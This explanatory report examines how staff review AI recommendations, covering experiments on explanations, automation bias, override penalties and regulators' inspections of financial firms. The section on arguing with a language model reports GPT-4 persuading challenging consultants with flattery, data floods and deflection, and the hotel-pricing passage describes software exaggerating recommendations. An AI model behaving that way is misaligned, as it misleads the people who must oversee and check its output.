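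In the newer version, screeners also rejected substantially more good proposals when the recommendation came with reasons. If an insurer's reviewers responded similarly, a persuasive argument for rejecting a valid claim could leave a customer unpaid. The overall agreement rate would hardly reveal the problem, since it was 73% with the recommendation alone and 75% with reasons.

The experiment used real applications but differs from most company reviews. Screeners had little time, many were students, and they did not have to answer to the applicants they rejected. The researchers also made GPT-4 deliberately strict. It recommended passing only 42% of the proposals, while people without AI passed 68%, so AI had an unusually large scope to change their decisions. The main finding about reasons depends on 17 proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds, and these may have differed from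 the others in ways unrelated to the type of criterion.

### When explanations help

Other experiments also suggest that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations from a language model did not improve people's decisions but increased their reliance on AI, even when it was wrong.

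Explanations can still help people understand a model. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues, who used a language model to turn technical measures of another model's reasoning into short stories. People who read the stories generally understood that model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw measures, but they were no more likely to agree with its decisions. That understanding is useful to validators and auditors, who need to know what a model relies on, and to customers who want to challenge a decision. A claims reviewer also needs some explanation to notice, for example, that the model misread the date on an invoice.

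The evidence against explanations is also weaker than some headlines suggest. Cohen and colleagues originally described a "persuasion paradox" in which fluent explanations made people rely on AI too much. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when shown a fluent explanation, but 37.5% when shown only the AI's estimate of its chance of being right. Cohen and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026 and removed the word "persuasion". The differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not quite statistically significant (p = .055), and they concluded that no single kind works best for every task.

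Whether the reviewer can check the explanation probably matters most. At the home insurer, a reviewer can check "the invoice is dated two days before the policy began" against two dates in the file. "The customer's account lacks the detail typical of a genuine loss" sounds just as reasonable but contains nothing definite to verify. The insurer could require each reason either to cite a document or field in the file or to be marked as only an impression. A true but irrelevant fact could still mislead a reviewer, so the insurer would need to test this format too.

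For subjective criteria, Lane and colleagues similarly suggest showing several perspectives instead of one confident argument. In the newer version of their study, they propose giving reasons both for and against, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone. Some of the screeners wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This would give the company a record of independent judgments to compare with the model's, but each case would take more time and effort.

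The best format also depends on which error is worse. Okoone reports that the researchers think explanations may suit fraud detection, where a company might want reviewers to be cautious. A persuasive reason to suspect a payment may do little harm if it leads to a quick and fair investigation, but could do much more if it leads directly to a refusal.

### Arguing with a language model

A reviewer who uses a chatbot can ask it to defend its recommendation, which isn't possible with fixed written reasons. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of such exchanges between Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees and GPT-4. The employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who had tried to check GPT-4's output. These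 consultants were part of a sample of 244, according to Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 often defended it more forcefully. It first added statistics and other information to support its original answer. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but did not change its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the consultant's emotions. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion but suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 sometimes flooded consultants with unrequested data and analyses.

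Long replies can make checking harder even if everything in them is true. Suppose a claims reviewer asks a chatbot why it recommended rejecting a storm damage claim, and it replies with ten figures on local rainfall and the average life of a roof. The reviewer now has ten more statements to verify, and none of them shows whether the claim's photograph is evidence of storm damage.

The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how much harm its replies did. Walsh does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong answer after challenging it. The consultants also chose when to challenge GPT-4 and when to stop. Those who got a satisfactory correction had little reason to continue, so the longest conversations may overrepresent cases where GPT-4 did not change its answer.

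Downes, a critic of the study, questions whether the business task had a correct answer. He also argues that a model asked to validate its answer can be expected to defend it, as a student might. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but this study cannot support such a broad claim. Many reviewers see only a score or a suggested action and have no chatbot to argue with, and those who have one can check the facts elsewhere.

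The researchers' most useful recommendation is to check the model's claims against other sources. A reviewer who doubts a figure should open the original document instead of asking the model whether it is sure. The researchers also suggest training staff to recognise persuasive techniques, asking the model for neutral answers, and running a separate AI "judge" to criticise its output. The judge could raise points that the reviewer missed, though it may make some of the same mistakes as the first model.

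### Labels and notices for staff

A notice can fail because staff don't remember it. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the researchers told managers who had drafted the documents in the introduction to a task that lasted only 20 minutes. Afterward, about 24% of the "AI tool" group could not correctly say who had drafted them. In the "AI employee" group, about 89% answered correctly, perhaps because the name and job title were unusual. A company can make a plain label harder to forget by putting it next to every recommendation instead of mentioning it once in training.

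Staff who know that a recommendation comes from AI may still find it hard to ignore. For *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer difficult questions or decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to AI almost never declined. They were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. The effect on declining was similar whether they asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen.

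Because the advice was always wrong by design, these results do not show how much AI reduces accuracy in ordinary use. They are more informative about people's willingness to admit doubt, which matters to companies that rely on escalation. A claims reviewer who would have passed a confusing file to a specialist may instead approve or reject it because the model supplied an answer. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made participants more willing to decline to answer, but they were still far less willing than people without AI.

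A notice should therefore tell reviewers what to do as well as where the recommendation came from. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that prompting people to review a language model's output can improve its quality. For a claim on an electric-bike battery, the home insurer's notice might read: "The claims model suggests rejection. It has not been tested on battery claims. Check the photographs and the policy terms before you decide. If you are unsure, send the claim to a specialist." The second sentence gives a specific reason for doubt, unlike a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The last gives the reviewer an acceptable alternative to guessing.

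None of these experiments tested that wording, and reviewers may stop reading any notice that appears on every file. The insurer could test the wording by randomly showing reviewers one of two versions and comparing the share of planted errors they catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 planted errors for each version. If it planted errors in 2% of files, the test would take about 35,000 files in total. The test would need more files if a few reviewers handled most of them, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

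## Experiments on reviewers' effort, attitudes and freedom to disagree

A reviewer who reads a notice and doubts the recommendation still has to act on that doubt, which takes effort and which a manager may not welcome. Some people are also more inclined than others to doubt AI. Researchers have studied these influences mostly in short tasks.

### The effort of correcting the AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested value to accept or flag as incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control which were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether people who flagged an error also had to type the correct value, and whether the most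 accurate participants could win a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

People who had to type the correct value flagged fewer suggestions and let more errors through. A company creates the same imbalance if its reviewers can accept a recommendation with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it.

But the extra step did not make people less accurate overall. In the 2025 version of the study, Beck and colleagues report that people who had to type were right 68% of the time and the others 66%, a difference that disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Typing also discouraged people from flagging correct suggestions (false alarms). With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, the rate of missed errors has a weight of four-sevenths in overall accuracy, and the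 rate of false alarms three-sevenths. If missed errors rose by 4 percentage points, for example, false alarms would have to fall by 10 points to produce a two-point gain in accuracy.

Whether a company should accept such a trade-off depends on how often its model is wrong and whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm. With the changes in that example, reviewers checking 1,000 claims files with 50 wrong suggestions would miss two more errors and raise 95 fewer false alarms. The home insurer would benefit if the two mistakes were equally harmful, but it might not if a false alarm takes ten minutes of a specialist's time and a missed error leaves a family unable to repair its roof.

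The effort needed to make changes also matters in real workplaces. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* uses a large set of hotel prices to study managers who set room rates with the help of software. The managers receive so many recommendations that they find it difficult to adjust prices. The software then has an incentive to exaggerate its recommendations so that managers act on them, which leads to poor prices. For instance, if a manager ignores any suggested change below $10, a system designed to get a $6 increase adopted might recommend $12. A manager or risk analyst who doesn't know this could mistake the $12 for the model's best estimate.

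Companies still need some record of why a reviewer disagreed. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether a suggestion is right and another supply the correction. At the insurer, the claims reviewer could click "doubtful" and a specialist could write up the decision. This needs more staff, and the specialist would start the file knowing that a colleague had doubts. A cheaper option is to ask for a short reason for every decision, so that accepting takes as much effort as rejecting. Some reviewers would probably pick the first reason on the list, so the insurer would have to check a few against the files.

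### Errors that reviewers miss

The kind of error affected correction rates much more than the typing did. Participants corrected 82% of values with simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or emissions category. They could find both kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. They corrected only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. On one table, the suggestion was correct but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants gave the right answer.

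This may be one reason why the bonus had no clear effect, since a bonus doesn't help people who don't know the rule. The bonus was also small. It paid £0.75 to the top 10%, so a participant with average chances could expect about 7.5 pence on top of the basic £1.95. The result is weak evidence of how a substantial bonus would affect a trained employee.

Time spent was also a poor guide to quality. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. A manager therefore can't conclude that a reviewer is checking files well just because they spend a minute on each one.

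Experts also miss errors, even obvious ones. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers randomly varied whether they told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or an AI system, and whether the student had four correct answers, worth 8 out of 10, or one, worth 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

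The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away.

| Mark the teachers reviewed | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the gap grew by 22%, or 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by only 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

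The AI label accounts for a small part of what the teachers missed. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and had the correct answers in front of them, their own marks kept almost half of the original error. Some may have done this on purpose, because they thought one answer mattered more than the others or judged the work differently. But many probably started from the 5 and adjusted too little.

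Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers asked about the grader's ability only after teachers had marked the work, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, whether the marks were harsh or lenient.

A wrong recommendation to refuse a loan or reject a claim harms the applicant or customer, much as a harsh mark harms a student. If the insurer plants errors in its review queue, it should therefore report the detection rate for wrong rejections separately from the rate for wrong approvals. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong approvals and 50% of wrong rejections would score 70% on an even mix, and the people responsible for treating customers fairly couldn't tell from that score that the reviewer misses half of the wrong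 rejections.

### Choosing reviewers

About a week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes towards AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who began with three wrong suggestions did no better on the next seven tables than people who began with three right ones, perhaps because participants already held firm views about AI or judged each table afresh.

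The Greek experiment found a similar pattern. The AI label clearly affected how teachers treated harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and had little or no clear effect among the others. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. In *Monash Business School's AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says the people pushing AI integration in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. A company faces the same risk if it asks the enthusiasts who proposed an AI project to review the AI's output.

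*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that participants who accepted more of an AI's faulty advice were also more willing to trust AI in health care, with a correlation of 0.35. Trust may have led them to overlook the errors, but they had already received the advice when their trust was measured, so overlooking the errors may instead have given them more reason to trust AI. Beck and colleagues ruled out this second explanation in their own study by measuring attitudes a week in advance. Some other trait, such as general caution, could still make people both sceptical of AI and good at checking.

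A company shouldn't simply fill its review team with sceptics, because in the emissions task they also flagged more of the correct suggestions. If a model is wrong in 2% of 1,000 files, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of good suggestions will find 16 errors and raise 98 false alarms. One who catches 60% and flags 4% will find 12 errors and raise about 39 false alarms. The first reviewer is the better choice only if catching four more errors is worth about 59 more unnecessary investigations.

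Staff could also easily game attitude surveys once they knew that the answers affected their jobs. The insurer would learn more by giving candidates old claims with known answers, including some that the model got right. Beck and colleagues recommend a diverse group of reviewers where possible, which reduces the risk that everyone tends to accept or reject the same things.

Training may help too, but the evidence is limited. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of people warned about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But people who have been warned may also be quicker to say that they saw errors. Megalokonomou and her colleagues are developing training that goes beyond general warnings and shows teachers how and when their own judgment is likely to fail.

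### Managers who penalise disagreement

A skilled reviewer may still follow bad advice if disagreeing could lower their pay. Mirko Kremer, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, and Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the business school ESMT Berlin, tested this in a laboratory. Participants received an AI recommendation and could follow it or use their own judgment. Managers then decided their bonuses, and the researchers varied how many of the recommendations the managers could see.

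*Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, the schools' press release on ResponseSource, reports that managers paid less to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when their decisions turned out better. Penalties were especially likely when the decision ended badly, according to Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*. The release does not give the number of participants or the size of the penalties. It says the results show over-reliance on AI "in many organisations", which a laboratory experiment cannot establish. The finding is a good reason for a company to examine its own bonuses, but it does not show how common or severe such penalties are at work.

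A calculation separate from the experiment shows how a penalty can change a reviewer's decisions. Suppose either the AI's recommendation or the reviewer's alternative is right. The reviewer earns a bonus B for a right decision, loses a penalty P for a wrong override, and loses nothing for a wrong acceptance. If the alternative has a probability q of being right, overriding pays qB − (1 − q)P on average and accepting pays (1 − q)B, so overriding pays more only if q is above (B + P)/(2B + P).

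With no penalty, that threshold is 50%. A penalty equal to the bonus raises it to 67%, and a penalty three times the bonus raises it to 80%. In the last case, a claims reviewer who is 75% sure that the model is wrong would do better to accept its recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) develop a more general model in which people treat a recommendation as the default and see a downside to departing from it. They give the example of a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment of a defendant.

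A manager who penalises overrides may be acting reasonably, because the manager can often see the recommendation and the result but not what the reviewer knew. If a customer explained a suspicious invoice by telephone and the reviewer did not write this down, approving the claim looks careless. Even a sound override sometimes has a bad result.

Other experiments found the opposite pressure, against relying on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment in which workers relied less on AI when evaluators could see how much they used it. The workers expected a human resources manager to give lower scores to people who relied on it heavily. When workers acted as evaluators, they also marked others down for this. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that concern about how others saw them led people to disregard AI advice and perform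 worse, even when no money depended on others' opinions of them.

When a company makes reviewers' choices visible, reviewers may follow the model too much or too little, depending on what they think the people who see those choices want. They could follow it too much if their manager has a target for AI adoption, or too little if their manager regards AI as a shortcut.

Gaskell reports that the Frankfurt and Berlin researchers recommend clear guidelines on when staff can override the AI, and tools that help managers evaluate the reasons for an override. The insurer could promise that no reviewer will lose pay over a single override if they recorded a reason based on the file before the outcome was known. It could also send individual override records to the risk team and show the head of claims only totals. The risk team would still need to look at each person's results over many cases to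 notice reviewers who override carelessly.

### When overrides do harm

Staff who feel free to disagree with a tool may do so badly. In a field experiment that Kesavan and Kushwaha published in *Management Science* in 2020, merchants at a car-parts retailer could override an automated stocking tool. Their overrides reduced profits overall. Profits fell on mature and declining products but rose on products in the growth stage, perhaps because the tool had little sales history for those products.

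Almog cites a finding that 90% of courtroom judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did at least as well, so a ban on overrides would also have removed some useful judgment.

People who can adjust a model's recommendations can also bring back biases that a company bought the model to reduce. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm's score. When they could adjust the score, bias from workplace relationships returned. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024, listed among Marina Chugunova's publications by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition) reports an experiment with 292 participants. They were more willing to use recommendations they could adjust, but the resulting decisions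 were less accurate. A company that measures only whether staff use its model could miss this loss of accuracy.

People can override AI wrongly without disliking machines. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgment. De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, as described by ESMT Berlin, suggests that people may also keep overriding a better machine because they never find out that it is better.

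The company can help by telling reviewers where their judgment is most likely to be useful. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested a warning shown when a case's values were unusual compared with the AI's training data, and an endorsement shown when they were typical. On average, the warning brought people's adjusted predictions 35% closer to the best possible prediction, the endorsement brought them 28% closer, and the two together brought them 49% closer. At the insurer, a claim for an electric-bike battery would trigger the warning, and a claim for an ordinary burst pipe would trigger the endorsement. But an endorsement might make reviewers less careful with a typical claim that the model gets wrong for some other reason, such as a forged invoice.

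To find out whether overrides help, the insurer can add each claim's outcome to its override log and compare results by type of claim. If overrides are usually right on battery claims and usually wrong on burst-pipe claims, the insurer could send battery claims to specialists and require a second opinion before anyone overrides the model on a burst-pipe claim. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an opinion piece from People Managing People, argues that such records also show whether staff have real authority to disagree.

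The log is less useful for ranking individuals. If a reviewer was right in 15 of 25 overrides, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%, so the reviewer could be doing harm or a great deal of good. Bonuses based on this figure would mostly reward luck and encourage reviewers to override only in the easiest cases.

### How far short tasks apply to office work

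Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of about nine minutes on their ten tables, and more than half of the suggestions on the seven scored tables were wrong. An office reviewer may handle similar files for years with a model that is wrong in 1% of them. People who meet an error every minute or two have good reason to stay alert, so the experiment may overstate how carefully people check when errors are rare. Beck and colleagues also note that typing corrections may feel more burdensome as a task goes on.

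Office reviewers, though, know their field better than most online participants, can ask a colleague and may hear from a customer when they get something wrong. A claims specialist would probably catch more than 31% of errors involving policy rules. The Greek teachers had relevant expertise, but they each marked only one exercise, for a fictional student, and had a checklist that made the fair mark easy to work out. Real grading is more ambiguous, which could lead teachers either to depend more on the AI or to think more for themselves.

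Studies of real professional work are less common. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* covers 39 papers in *Management Science*, and only eight are field experiments. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) used a realistic task. It had teams check whether the results of research papers could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did no better on most measures than teams without it and detected fewer major errors. Newer models might make better assistants, but they could also give people more reason to stop checking their output.

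Office workers may also skip checks because no one pays attention to the errors. *Axios' AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper which found that this was the main reason service workers neglected to check AI-generated content. Short experiments can't measure this effect well, because participants know that a researcher will look at their answers.

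## What regulators found when they inspected companies

Few researchers can study reviewers on the job, because companies seldom open their files to outsiders, but financial regulators can demand to see those files. A risk manager answering a survey may say in good faith that the company's model inventory is complete when it isn't. A regulator can check by requesting the inventory and, separately, details of the models in use, then comparing the two.

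Firms can't tell regulators about models their staff have forgotten. Much of what regulators review is also paperwork. They seldom pick firms at random, so their findings don't show how common a fault is across an industry.

### ASIC's baseline from December 2023

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates how financial firms treat their customers. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. In December 2023, these firms had 624 AI use cases in operation or development that affected consumers. ASIC asked each firm about its risks and controls, read its policies and other documents, and met 12 of the firms in June 2024. It did not test whether individual models treated customers well.

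Three firms reported more than 100 AI use cases each, and 11 reported fewer than six. These counts are approximate because some large firms listed several use cases on one line. Most models helped staff make decisions or work faster. Generative AI accounted for only 5% of the use cases in operation but 22% of those in development, so the report is a baseline for an older mix of models.

ASIC placed the firms on a spectrum with three broad types of governance:

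- **Latent:** the firm had not considered AI separately and relied entirely on its existing rules. Any weakness in those rules carried over to AI.
- **Decentralised:** the firm had considered AI's risks but adapted existing arrangements and left much to individual departments. A department might propose a use case and own the model, without any senior executive being accountable for AI across the firm.
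- **Centralised:** the firm had an AI strategy, clear accountability at the top, policies covering a model's whole life, and regular reports to the board.

Whether a company centralises its AI governance affects who learns about a model. At a home insurer with decentralised governance, the claims department could manage its model well without the product team ever hearing of it. Centralised governance gives the product team one place to ask, but a central committee may know little about what happens in individual claims files.

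Seven of the 23 firms had, or were setting up, a committee or council to oversee AI. The better ones brought together executives from several departments and had authority over how the firm used AI, while the poorer ones met infrequently and had vague mandates. Surveying firms only on whether they had an AI committee would not distinguish between the two.

ASIC then compared each firm's governance with its AI use:

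| AI use | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 2 firms | 8 firms |
| Limited | 9 firms | 4 firms |

Eight of the ten heavier users had relatively mature governance, compared with four of the 13 lighter users. ASIC was most concerned about the two firms whose governance lagged behind their use. Both were relatively small, and neither used generative AI. The nine firms with little AI and little governance posed less risk at the time, but that could change if they bought more models before writing rules for them.

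Many firms seemed likely to expand their use of AI before their governance was ready. Fourteen planned to increase their use, and 13 of these were also improving their governance or planning to. Only one appeared to have made the improvements before the expected increase.

ASIC judged maturity by firms' governance arrangements and did not measure customers' outcomes, so the table can't show that firms with mature governance made fewer wrong decisions. The policies also had gaps. Twelve firms had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and only ten had any that addressed telling customers about AI. Some of those ten only prompted staff to consider whether to tell customers. ASIC did not report how many firms tell their own staff that a recommendation comes from a model.

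### A credit model that its own firm called a black box

One firm that ASIC describes used a model to score how likely applicants were to default. The score was one input to credit decisions and could contribute to a refusal or a smaller loan. The firm had ten AI use cases but no AI strategy, no policies on designing or overseeing AI, and no risk rating for any of the use cases.

About ten months after the model went into use, a senior committee received an internal report saying that the developers had built it with "limited understanding" of the outside platform they used. Important documentation was missing, and the firm had no proper monitoring process. The report called the model a "black box" because nobody could explain which variables affected an applicant's score, or how. The firm kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler model that staff could explain.

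The internal report challenged the model and eventually led to a change. But an independent validator could have raised most of the same points before launch, when fixing the problems would have delayed the project but kept them from affecting applicants. ASIC does not say whether the firm warned any staff who used the scores. US bank supervisors advise banks to give such a warning when they use a model before validating it.

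The internal report also described the model as stable, but acknowledged that the firm had limited ability to monitor it. Stable results would not have shown that the model was accurate, because a model that overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants by the same amount every month also produces stable results.

The firm still planned to use more AI and told ASIC that it would otherwise be "left behind" by competitors. That pressure makes it harder for a risk team to delay a launch, especially if the firm has no written standard for the model.

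### Missing models and changed scores

Another firm required staff to enter every model in a register and had built a system to manage each model's approvals and reviews. While answering ASIC's request, it found that some models were missing from the register and that staff had not always followed the system. Until then, its managers could have unknowingly given an inaccurate account of the arrangement. Other firms needed extra time to list their use cases, and ASIC suspected that some of them had no inventory or kept records in several registers.

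A company can estimate how many use cases its inventory is missing by checking it against a second source. Suppose the home insurer's inventory lists 90 use cases. The risk team searches purchase records and finds 40 use cases, 30 of which are in the inventory. If the inventory covers the same 75% of all use cases, the total is about 120, so about 30 are missing. The real gap is probably larger, because a model bought through the purchasing department is more likely to be listed than one an analyst built alone.

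Two more firms, which ASIC calls Licensee A and Licensee B, used models to score the risk of default. An outside vendor recalibrated Licensee A's scores, changing how they related to the underlying risk. Licensee A noted that there had not been time for thorough testing, and nobody documented the effect of the change. Licensee B noticed unexpected scores during routine weekly monitoring. It looked for the root cause and found that no customers had been harmed, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm its monitoring prevented.

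Recalibration can change decisions even if everyone keeps following the same rule. Suppose a score of 600 meant a 4% chance of default before the change and means 6% afterwards. A bank that keeps 600 as its cut-off will start making riskier loans without having decided to. Loan officers who have learned from experience what 600 meant will also misjudge applicants unless someone sends them a change notice.

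Some firms responded to odd results by adjusting the model until its outputs looked acceptable to the business. In one case, a model underestimated the risk of a group of customers, so the firm changed the model's settings, which raised the prices it offered the whole group. The firm kept these settings even though it acknowledged that some of the customers might qualify for lower prices under assessments it introduced later. ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered what this meant for its duty to treat customers fairly. A pricing team that knew only the new prices would have had no reason to object.

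Companies may also fail to apply newer rules to older models. One insurer had begun to require staff to consider whether to tell customers about AI, but it had not applied this requirement to a claims model it had used for several years. An auditor who reads the current policy could easily assume that it covers every model, so the inventory should record which version of the policy each model has met.

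### APRA's findings in 2026

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, which run pension funds. In late 2025 it examined how a group of the largest used AI. APRA (2026) reported the results in a letter to the whole industry on 30 April. By then, many firms were trying out or introducing AI for work such as sorting claims, processing loan applications and dealing with customers.

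| Area | What APRA found | Minimum it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management, and boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries | Enough understanding to set direction and challenge management; a strategy with monitoring and clear triggers for action |
| Governance | Few firms had put their governance into practice; controls on monitoring, changing and retiring models were weak | Policies and reporting lines; ownership through a system's whole life; an inventory of AI tools and use cases; human involvement in high-risk decisions; staff training |
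| Testing | Firms relied on samples and one-off tests, and few monitored continuously | Risk assessments before launch and afterwards; continuous monitoring in proportion to how critical the use is |
| Risk and audit staff | Many lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI | Technical ability to assess AI systems independently |
| Suppliers | Some firms depended heavily on one provider, and few had tested a way to replace it | A map of the supply chain; contracts that provide enough information; a credible way to switch |

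A vendor's presentation can be accurate and still leave a board badly informed. If the vendor reports that its claims model is right 95% of the time on test data, the home insurer's directors still don't know how well it handles claims involving electric-bike batteries, which the vendor never tested, or how often the insurer's own reviewers catch its mistakes. APRA was concerned that boards had not examined risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations. The directors could get a more useful account from the risk team or internal audit, if those teams have the skills.

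One-off tests go out of date when a model changes. Suppose the home insurer tests its model on 300 claims on 1 January and finds that about 1% of the suggestions are wrong. On 1 March the vendor updates the model, and the error rate rises to 3%. If the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and waits a year between tests, the model will make about 1,700 additional wrong suggestions in the ten months before the next test.

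Spreading the 300 test files over the year would not help much, because 25 files a month are too few to reveal such a change reliably. It would be better to track simple measures across all claims, such as the share that the model suggests rejecting. With about 8,300 claims a month, chance alone would usually move a rejection share of 8% by less than one percentage point, so a jump to 10% would stand out. The cause might be a storm or a wave of fraud rather than a fault in the model, but the jump would give the team a reason to pull a larger sample straight away.

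APRA found that risk and internal audit teams often lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and automated decisions, and that their checks often lagged behind deployment. Such teams have the independence and perhaps the standing for effective challenge, but not the expertise. The findings suggest that large Australian firms often launched AI without waiting for skilled reviewers. In the UK, by contrast, second-line teams' caution may be delaying AI projects, and a shortage of AI expertise is one possible reason, according to the Bank of England's (2026) summary of three roundtables with firms in late 2025.

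APRA was also concerned about staff who used AI tools outside approved controls. Firms often relied on written policies or on finding misuse afterwards, and had few technical restrictions to prevent it. A colleague may receive a recommendation from such a tool without a label showing that AI was used, and the tool may have no model owner or entry in the inventory.

APRA's letter is less detailed than ASIC's report. It describes no individual cases, and it doesn't say how many firms took part or give numbers for "few" and "many". The samples also differ, so the two reviews can't show whether governance improved or got worse after 2023. The laggards in ASIC's review were relatively small, but APRA found weaknesses among the country's largest institutions, so size and money evidently don't guarantee good controls.

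Insurance News reports that APRA has no plans to add requirements but expects firms to close the gap between the AI they use and their ability to control it. APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately, and pursue enforcement where appropriate. The list of minimum arrangements therefore carries more weight than ordinary advice, though it is not a new law.

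### Reviews in Singapore and the UK

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and published its observations as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). MAS set out to collect good practices, so the paper is better evidence of what banks can do than of what they usually do. It does not give the number of banks reviewed.

According to the paper, some banks had built tools or portals to help staff identify and classify AI. The model risk team often ran this process, for example by having staff formally confirm which models they used. It could also make the final ruling on whether something counted as AI. Most banks had dedicated software for their inventories, but a few still used spreadsheets, which go out of date more easily. The inventories generally recorded each model's approved scope, owner, validators and users. The list of users is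 particularly useful because the model owner can see from it whom to notify when the model changes.

Suppliers can also add AI to software that a company already uses. Some of the banks were exploring contract clauses requiring suppliers to tell them before adding AI to an existing product, and surveys asking suppliers whether their products contained AI. Most had arrangements for suppliers to notify them of new versions. MAS points out that a supplier may not report a change it considers immaterial, and the supplier may judge that wrongly. For example, a small update that affects only photographs taken at night could matter a great deal to an insurer that handles many burglary claims.

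Purchased models were common in Australia too. ASIC found that outside companies had developed at least half of the models at 13 of the 23 firms it examined. One firm could not identify the AI technique behind some of its models because vendors were reluctant to share details. Another required suppliers to prove that an independent party had validated a model, then did its own validation before using it.

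In Singapore, one bank required independent validation of every AI model. Most of the others required it only for higher-risk models and used peer review for the rest. Another development team in the same unit or reporting line usually did the peer review. That team might well understand the model but could find it awkward to criticise close colleagues.

The risk rating therefore decides who checks a model, and an ineffective human reviewer can lower that rating. Most banks considered how much they relied on AI when rating a model, and MAS lists a human in the loop among the factors that can reduce the risk from that reliance. Suppose the home insurer lowers its claims model from high to medium risk because a reviewer confirms each rejection. The model then gets a peer review instead of independent validation. If the reviewer accepts almost everything, the model has lost its independent validation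 because of a human check that barely works. The insurer could avoid this by rating the model as if there were no reviewer, and lowering the rating only after a test with planted errors shows that reviewers catch most mistakes.

Several of the Singapore banks had also set up forums where business, risk, legal, technology and audit staff discussed AI. These forums can help teams notice gaps between their duties, though internal auditors would do better to attend as observers than to vote on use cases they may later audit.

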